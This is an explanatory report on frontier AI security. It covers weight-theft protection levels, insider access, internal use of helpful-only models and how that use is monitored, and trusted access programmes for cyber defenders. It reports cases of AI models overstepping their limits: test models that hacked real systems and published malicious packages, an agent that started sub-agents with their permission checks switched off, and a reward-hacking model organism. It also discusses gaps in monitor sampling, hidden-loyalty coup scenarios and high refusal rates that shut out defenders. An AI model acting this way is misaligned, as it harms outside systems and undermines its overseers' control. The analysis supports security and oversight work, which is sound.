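| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, access logs, standard security products |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups with other priorities | Weights on servers only, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
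| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
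| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The few operations that such a state puts first | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The measures are layered so that an attacker who breaks through one barrier still faces another. But strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, if a developer guards its main copy of the weights perfectly but forgets a second copy on an ordinary server, a thief can steal the second copy.

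The levels rest on expert judgement, not on measured rates of successful break-ins. The experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require, but they disagreed more about the stronger attackers at levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

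The strongest attackers are worth taking seriously. They have already broken into American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. A state can also reuse a hacking tool, so each further attack costs it much less than the price of the tool suggests. North Korea allegedly spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on hacking.

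### What the protections involve and what they cost

The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people near them. From level 2 on, developers should store the weights only on a limited number of monitored servers and never on personal devices. Lisa Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number of people with access reduced to the low tens. Others considered that unnecessary or unworkable, since researchers use the weights all the time. As a compromise, level 3 has staff use the weights through software that makes them hard to copy.

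Limiting outgoing data slows theft because model weights are so large. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.54 terabytes. If a developer capped the data leaving its storage at one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost 18 days to copy a model of that size, which gives the security team time to notice. But that cap would allow only about 160 thousand-word answers per second, at roughly six kilobytes each, and a popular service sends out far more. The developer would therefore have to raise the cap or apply it to each group of machines separately, and a thief could then copy from several groups at once. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some found it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and severely hamper legitimate users.

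Encryption protects stored weights, but an ordinary computer must decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer can then read them from memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by using special hardware that keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area and gives the key only to approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for large-scale use with AI models.

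A separate network is the most disruptive protection. At level 5, all weights except the copies that serve customers stay on a network with no outside connection. The customer-serving copies are harder to protect because they have to receive requests and send back answers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites for them, with one-way data links. The operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Under the 2024 version of level 5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault in the service.

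Checks on staff also become more intrusive from level to level. At level 4, the developer occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors, and at level 5 nobody may go near the weights unsupervised. Suppliers need checking too, because an attacker can tamper with equipment before the developer buys it. At level 3, the developer checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. At level 5, it may use only hardware and software that it makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source, which is hard for companies that depend on other firms' chips.

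RAND does not estimate the monetary cost of any of these measures. It reports that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, that level 4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than level 3, and that parts of level 5 may take years to build. The experts disagreed most about the measures most damaging to productivity, collaboration and company culture, so estimates of lost research speed are little more than opinions. A 2026 draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, calls for data-centre security that is "productivity-optimised", which suggests its drafters expect developers to resist anything else.

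### What developers claim, and what outsiders can check

Most leading developers have promised some protection for their models' weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of the 12 safety policies AI developers had published by December 2025 include weight security measures.

Developers' security promises cover different attackers. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compared the claims of four developers that had recently conceded that their best models might help someone make biological weapons. Google DeepMind claimed level 2 security, which he found credible but too low for such models. OpenAI claimed to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk without naming any attackers, and he guessed that its security was slightly above level 2. xAI claimed that it could stop a motivated attacker without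 state backing, which he thought very implausible because even Google did not claim as much. Anthropic claimed to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on outgoing bandwidth, a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and control over which software runs on staff devices. ("AI Safety Level 3" is Anthropic's own grade and does not correspond exactly to RAND's level 3.) *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, counts the software control as a level 4 measure. It treats the bandwidth limit as a step towards level 4, because Anthropic enforces the limit in the network and level 4 requires it in hardware. The essay puts the leading developers at roughly level 3 overall, but gives no evidence for each company.

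Anthropic has weakened its promises to protect model weights from stronger attackers. Its 2025 policy included a future standard that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", as quoted by Stein-Perlman. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. The company does not commit to meeting that recommendation unilaterally, but it promises to maintain or improve its present protections and to carry out "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), work on two moonshot projects had begun by April. This research may eventually produce the protection, but completing it would not guarantee that Anthropic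 could keep a state out.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Full disclosure would help attackers, and Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap partly for that reason. The company has committed to an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether it followed its own procedures, not whether the security works. Anthropic must also let outside experts review a risk report if it covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review at other times, but the results may stay private.

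A better check would be an attempted theft by a skilled outside team with access to the system's design and code. RAND includes such exercises from level 3 on. The developer could publish who made the attempt and whether they reached the weights, without revealing their methods. A failed attempt would not prove that a state would fail, but the public would learn more from it than from the phrase "sufficiently minimized".

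### The exclusion of insiders

Anthropic's claim to be highly protected has a disputed exception. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under the new protections, the company revised its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its standard covers. It defined them as insiders who have access to "systems that process model weights" or can request it for a limited time. The standard still covered employees without such access. RAND's level 3 is supposed to withstand insiders, so a standard with this exception falls short of level 3.

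Anthropic argued that the biological danger it had in mind required large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. But one thief could give everyone an unguarded model by publishing the weights, and Anthropic could not patch that model as it could patch a jailbreak. Anthropic also considered the number of employees who could steal the weights too small to affect the risk much. This argument is better, since a small group of vetted employees is less likely to include a thief than a large one, but a hacker who takes over an employee's account also gets that employee's access.

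Stein-Perlman makes this last point and calls the exclusion "dubious", because a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to everyone who can hack one of them. If Anthropic's controls can't stop a dishonest employee, they may not stop a hacker who hijacks an employee's account, which makes its claim to withstand organised criminals harder to believe. Requiring two people to approve access would help against both. Stein-Perlman presumes that Anthropic added the exclusion because it could not meet the old standard, which the timing supports but does not prove.

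In a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka extended the criticism to Anthropic's suppliers. Claude runs in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, and Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could get unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

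Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the protections also applied in cloud environments, and later said that the May revision addressed the concern. A second respondent, defending Anthropic's policy, counted people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorised access to the weights. Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean 50 to 100 people at Anthropic, and he estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. The second respondent doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such access, but could not explain why the policy referred to access to systems rather than access to the weights.

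The discussion did not settle whether such a theft would work. One participant pointed out that Amazon had designed its Nitro System so that no employee, however senior, could read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in it. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing called for protections that most data centres lacked. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. Nobody showed that the weights could be extracted, so the discussion is much stronger evidence that Anthropic's promise was unclear than that its weights were exposed.

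Anthropic now recommends stricter treatment of insiders once AI can automate AI research. Developers should then show that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use such AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour.

### Leaked weights and lesser breaches

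RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of his company's model, which reportedly performed nearly as well as GPT-4.

Other incidents involved access to a model or information about it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the model's limited release began. Such a group can misuse the model while its access lasts, but it does not have a copy, and the developer can shut it out.

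The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview through a misconfigured publishing system, and then the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, which runs on a Claude model but does not contain the model's weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Such information can help a rival that has chips and researchers train its own model, but is of little use to a criminal who wants a finished one. It is also harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a research idea can be passed on in a short conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen.

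Anthropic's three incidents of 2026 show carelessness, and a contractor's access could become the first step in a larger theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats the incidents as evidence of a low general standard of security, but they are weak evidence about the controls on the weights themselves, which a developer can guard more closely than its publishing system.

The public record is also a poor guide to what states have done. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-equipped state hackers had never become public, and most intruders of this kind stay undetected for years. A short list of leaks is some evidence that few thieves have stolen weights and published them, because publication is easy to notice. A state would probably use stolen weights quietly, without adding to that list.

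### How much security is enough?

How much security a model needs depends partly on who might want to steal it and what they could do with it. Stein-Perlman considered security level 3 appropriate for the models of August 2025, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them and give extremists some help with biological weapons. He thought real assurance would require level 5, since a state could also steal the weights and then sell, publish or carelessly store them.

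A developer has to protect a model's weights for months rather than decades. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones at hacking after four to seven months, so a criminal with stolen weights would have a head start of roughly that length. The head start could be longer for a model far ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was. The protection has to hold while the model is most valuable and the developer's own researchers are using it most heavily.

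The main argument against level 5, the highest level, is that if only one company accepts its delays, less careful companies may overtake it and set the pace for everyone. Stein-Perlman concludes that even a company focused on safety should not adopt level 5 alone. Anthropic gives the same reason for not unconditionally following its own industry-wide recommendations. In the policies Stein-Perlman quotes, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as its own stayed stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

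This argument is strongest for measures that slow down research, such as a separate network. It does little to justify leaving weights on laptops. It also leaves out theft, which can erase the lead of a developer that saved time on security. Stein-Perlman himself worries that if rivals can immediately steal an AI that speeds up research, its developer can't slow down for safety without being overtaken. So a company may need level 5 in order to slow down safely later, but be unable to adopt it now without falling behind.

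Developers can respond to competitive pressure by making their promises conditional on what competitors do, but such promises work badly for security. Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' overall protection against catastrophic risks if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models has contained those risks, but it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. Developers have good reason to hide the details of their security from one another, so each could wait indefinitely for proof that the others had acted. Competition has already weakened promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when approaching dangerous thresholds, in some cases citing competitors.

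Habryka suggests that weak security might have benefits. A company might hesitate to spend $100 billion on training a model that its rivals could steal, which would slow the race. Governments could also examine stolen weights to see whether a model threatened them. He calls this a terrible substitute for proper auditing, and is unsure whether good security at Anthropic would help or harm the world. His argument works only if the thieves are rivals or governments that keep the weights to themselves, but the same weaknesses would also let in criminals, who might publish the weights.

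A government could change the competitive calculation by helping every developer at once. Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined the security levels, proposes a national programme for the United States in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A shared programme would reduce a careful American company's disadvantage against its American rivals, though not against foreign ones.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests first securing the internal models that are more dangerous than developers' public ones, such as helpful-only models and versions with extra training in hacking or biology. It proposes enough security to stop the standard operations of leading state hackers, which is roughly level 4. No paying customers depend on a helpful-only model that a few testers use, so isolating it should cause relatively little disruption. But the essay's list also includes models with access to the company's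 training systems. Researchers may rely on these models every day, and isolating them would bring back much of the delay that the proposal is meant to avoid.

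## Who inside a developer can use a model without safeguards, and who checks them?

Protecting a model's weights from theft does not restrict the people a developer gives access to. Researchers, contractors and outside testers often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public product, or none. In 2026, some of these versions attacked real computer systems by accident. A longer-term worry is that a company's own leaders could use such a model to gain power.

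### Why developers keep helpful-only models

Developers keep helpful-only models mainly for danger tests, where refusals would hide what the model can do.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that helpful-only versions of the model existed before its public release and that their test scores influenced how strictly the company protected it. During training, Anthropic saved copies of the model at different points, called "snapshots". It ran its danger tests on several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the final candidate for release. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking, so Anthropic used the highest score that any of them reached. Specialist teams wrote up the results, and a separate internal team criticised their report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the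 company's safety policy, then decided which protections the model needed.

Developers can also use a helpful-only version to test whether a model would be dangerous if it didn't refuse. In July, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The finished model refused, while the helpful-only version tried but fell well short of being able to run one by itself.

Some research also needs models that misbehave. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes "model organisms", which researchers train to show a particular fault so that they can study it. In one example, from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy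 an automatic grader. The experiment helped to explain how bad training produces bad behaviour, but it left the company with a dangerous model to secure.

### Who uses them, and who would notice

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that helpful-only models are common at the leading companies, both in tests and among staff. Outsiders see almost nothing of this use, and developers have published little about which employees may use the models or for what. Anthropic has said more than most about how it monitors internal use, chiefly in its August 2026 Risk Report.

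A security blogger's commentary on that document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists how much internal traffic automatic monitors check. One monitor checks all answers with extended reasoning from common agent programs (an agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools). A stronger monitor, whose input also includes the request, checks 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. Around 50 suspicious cases a week reach human researchers.

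A monitor that samples few exchanges is most likely to miss short projects. If it picks exchanges independently at a rate of 0.2%, there is about an 82% chance that it will read none of a project's 100 exchanges. At 25%, it would almost certainly read at least one. A monitor can also fail to spot a problem in an exchange it reads. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system early in the year and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time of the report. The company also acknowledges that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off.

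In one accident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have blocked those agents. By the end of August, it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

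Contractor access was a much larger gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run for about 50,000 people who rated and tested Claude's answers through outside vendors. The vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with basic skills. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flagged conversations, so nobody was alerted.

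Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It had another model search them for harmful biology, and staff read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about the 11 months, although the search model may have missed harmful conversations. No such check was possible for the unlogged employee.

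The earlier dispute over whether Anthropic has dozens or thousands of insiders was about access to the weights. Far more people can use a model with a safeguard missing, and a company that counts only those with access to the weights will overlook most of them.

### Accidents in tests

For hacking tests, developers and their partners also switch off the classifiers of models that have had ordinary safety training. Several such models have acted on real systems outside the test. OpenAI's models got into other organisations' systems during an evaluation in July 2026, and the hosting site Hugging Face was among their targets. Disclosure of this incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

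Anthropic eventually found four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

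The UK AI Security Institute had a separate accident with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately connected to the internet. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

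Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models as well as the open connection, because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, though a simulation may be a poor guide to what they would do on real systems.

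Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. These classifiers are meant to stop malicious customers, but they would also have contained a model that went too far on its own. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were misled by its written conclusion that the systems were simulated.

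Nobody noticed the incidents when they happened. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

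Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It added a classifier that watches for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Partners who test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to a set of rules:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
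- The partner checks beforehand that the environment holds and that the task is solvable, since an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a way around it.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the run in real time and stops it if the model goes beyond those limits.

OpenAI made similar changes. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that OpenAI paused some work with models that could run code or reach the internet, and strengthened the isolation of the rest. It also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. That is much faster than several months, but a fast agent can still do a lot of damage in 30 minutes.

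### Could leaders use an unrestricted model to seize power?

In the accidents, the models did more than anyone had asked. A model that did exactly what its user asked would pose a different danger if the user were the head of the company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this.

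The argument starts from a forecast that AI will surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The influence-campaign test of Opus 5 suggests that present models fall short of this. But Anthropic considers it plausible that as early as 2027 its systems could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including weapons development. Although this is a company's forecast about its own product, it gives Anthropic a good reason to decide now who would control such a system.

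Coup plotters, and even dictators, depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, their refusal would matter less. As long as armies consist mainly of people, a plotter would still seem to need soldiers to drive tanks and occupy a parliament building. But AI could more easily replace people who work at computers, as in surveillance, propaganda, administration and hacking. A plotter who needs far fewer helpers is also less likely to be betrayed.

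The AI must also obey the plotters. Forethought, the research organisation that published the argument, describes three ways this could happen. The leaders of an institution could openly make its AI workforce loyal to themselves. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others trust and use. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems. A helpful-only model makes the last case simple, because it already does what its user asks. If none existed, a leader could have one made, because anyone with the weights can remove refusals with little work.

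Engineers would have to carry out that order, and some might object or tell others. This is a real obstacle in a company whose staff question orders, but the plotter may need only one or two willing engineers. The AI's obedience is also less certain than the argument assumes. Mythos 5 pursued a narrow task by means nobody had approved, and a plotter who replaced human helpers with such models would have few people left to keep them in check. That might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would add the danger of the AI itself getting out of control.

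Finally, the plot requires that nobody outside the company can match the plotters' AI. So far, leads have been short. Open-weight models have caught up with closed ones in hacking within months, and rival companies are closer. A company may also have a better model than the ones it sells. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that it does not currently plan to release. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, which he equates with about a month of progress. Its lead was larger on a test of how well models can replace Anthropic's own researchers, where it scored 62.8% against Mythos 5's 50.3%. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capabilities.

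Neither figure looks like the overwhelming advantage that a coup would require. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with a later stage, and a lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up the development of better AI. Nobody knows whether that will happen, or how long rivals would take to catch up. A takeover by insiders is therefore conceivable, but the argument gives no basis for estimating how likely it is. Its weakest points at present are the soldiers and the short leads. Both could change with little warning, so it makes sense to introduce checks first, especially as most of those checks would also catch accidents.

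Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse inside AI projects, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the best systems with several parties so that nobody has sole access. Sharing also adds risk, because each additional party that holds a powerful model could misuse it or have it stolen. Letting a few independent institutions use the model under supervision, without giving them the weights, would avoid much of this risk.

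### Checks on internal use

The checks differ mainly in whether they would still work if the company's leaders were the problem.

| Check | Main use | Weakness | Adopted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named users and purposes | Keeps out staff who have no need of the model | Leaders write the list | Little public evidence |
| Two-person approval | Stops one dishonest employee or one hijacked account | Both people may answer to the same boss | At Anthropic, for access to weights |
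| Logs that leaders cannot alter | Reveal misuse afterwards, by anyone | Somebody independent has to read them | In part; Anthropic is building central records |
| Outside evaluators in the company | Can question what managers approve or hide | The company may limit what they see | Anthropic has committed to it |
| Reports on internal use | Show outsiders the gaps that the company has found | The company writes and edits them | At Anthropic, every three to six months |

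To keep a list of users and purposes, a company must know which models it has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes an inventory of all internal models, with an assessment of what each can do, which company systems it can reach and what a malicious person could do with it. This matters for helpful-only versions because a company may never test a model it does not intend to release. OpenAI's policy requires extra protection during development for a model that reaches its highest danger level, "Critical". The policy would not require this for a helpful-only version of a less capable model, even if that version was more dangerous than the public one. A company could also make a helpful-only version for each round of tests and delete it afterwards. A leader could still order another, but colleagues might question such an unusual order.

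Anthropic's two-person rule covers access to the weights. An employee can send requests to a helpful-only model through an internal service without access to the weights, so the rule would also have to cover switching off safeguards to prevent one person from doing this alone. The company is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, but a determined insider may find a way around them.

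Anthropic aims to have central logs of its AI development in place by January 2027. It has also begun digitally signing all the text that passes in and out of its internal models. A signature shows whether anybody has changed a record since the system made it. The signatures would protect against dishonest leaders only if somebody outside their control held the keys and a second copy of the log. Otherwise a leader could order staff to sign a false record, or could switch off the logging, as happened by accident with the contractors.

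Much of what outsiders know about internal use, including the unlogged employee and the contractors, comes from reports. Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish such a report every three to six months. IAPS, a think tank, has proposed a common standard for these reports that would fit the laws now requiring some of them.

But Anthropic chooses what to leave out of its reports. Before publishing the August report, it used Mythos 5 to check whether the draft was misleading, giving the model access to internal messages, documents and code. The resulting review called the draft largely faithful but criticized Anthropic for removing one of the most informative incidents, The Next Web reports. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but a 24-minute review by its own model is no substitute for an independent one. METR carried out an outside review of a trial report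 in 2025, with access to the complete text, including the passages that Anthropic (2025) kept from the public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report was published.

Outside evaluators with a permanent place in the company could examine events that no report mentions. Anthropic has committed to admitting some and plans to publish a proposal in December 2026 on how governments could support their access, funding and independence. Its agreement with METR about the four hacking incidents gives an idea of the access they would need. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. That may be enough to investigate known accidents,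 but an evaluator meant to notice abuse by the company's leaders would need a contract that those leaders can't let expire and someone outside the company to report to.

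## When should outsiders get a model with fewer safeguards?

Developers also give models with fewer safeguards to people outside the company, most of whom defend computer systems. They do so because defenders and attackers often need the same help. A security team has to find a flaw before fixing it, and may have to prove that an attacker could exploit it. A criminal takes the same two steps. A classifier evaluates the request without knowing who sent it, so it can't block criminals without also blocking security teams that make the same request.

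Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work to limit what attackers can do with them. These blocks also shut out defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

### The Hugging Face investigation

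The best-known case comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to leading models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

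The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on its own machines. They used the model to help work out the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days.

Hugging Face guessed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that the intruders were in fact OpenAI's test models, running with reduced refusals. They therefore had fewer safeguards than the models the investigators could get.

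Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote in response that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones", as CNA reported. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, similarly argued that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts them at a disadvantage, and that the gap will widen as open models improve.

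Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, wanted to keep the safeguards but said developers should decide which users get which capabilities, instead of applying one refusal policy to everyone. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face within days by admitting the company to its trusted access programme. Hugging Face's disclosure is closer to Kothari's view than to its co-founder's. The company wrote that the case is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

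Delangue's conclusion goes further than the case supports, because removing the safeguards for everyone would also help the next attacker. Kothari's solution, trusted access, has limits too. A company that first applies during a break-in will probably get its answer too late. It would also have to send the log, with all the credentials in it, to another company, whereas with GLM-5.2 nothing left Hugging Face's machines. The case best supports allowing this particular kind of work. Anyone could already use GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack log, so blocking the same task on Claude kept very little from attackers.

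### How OpenAI vets defenders

Attackers have tricked models by claiming to do defensive work, so a developer needs evidence from outside the conversation that such a claim is true. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since August, the programme has had two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits and staging authorised attacks to test a system.

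Companies, governments and adults with a paid account can apply for Blue. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says it may make a few exceptions. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and customer checks like those banks use. They also need a physical security key, a small login device whose secret can't be copied. Organisations describe their security work and name the workspace they will use. OpenAI then considers the risk and the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity in general, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

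The two tiers lift different safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the system-level safeguards that screened requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse less and do better at certain hacking tasks.

OpenAI compared them on advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting round a login. Sol responded to 1.5% of the requests with every safeguard on and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0%. An earlier specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had responded to 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference here because Sol's trained refusals blocked nearly all the requests on their own. The test was OpenAI's own, and it didn't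 measure whether the responses worked. It also covered the kind of work that Red is meant for, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with reading logs or analysing malware.

OpenAI is stricter with its strongest models. At the end of November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards for everyone without Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI classes as Critical for hacking, requires separate approval on top of Red. Organisations can use it through the API only from approved IP addresses.

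Approval has no effect until an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Users of OpenAI's coding app then turn it on when they need it. OpenAI continues to monitor use, and some refusals remain even under Red. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also monitors for actions the user isn't authorised to take, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

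Individuals can lose their approval if they turn off the extra account protection or no longer have a valid security key. They keep their ordinary account, but to regain approval they must prove their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI does not promise to readmit them. For organisations, OpenAI relies partly on the contract. If somebody uses a customer's approved credentials to break the programme's rules and harms others, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual limit on the customer's liability does not apply. Governments are exempt if the law forbids them to accept such a term.

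### How Anthropic sells one model in two forms

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to partners such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The public could not use the model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

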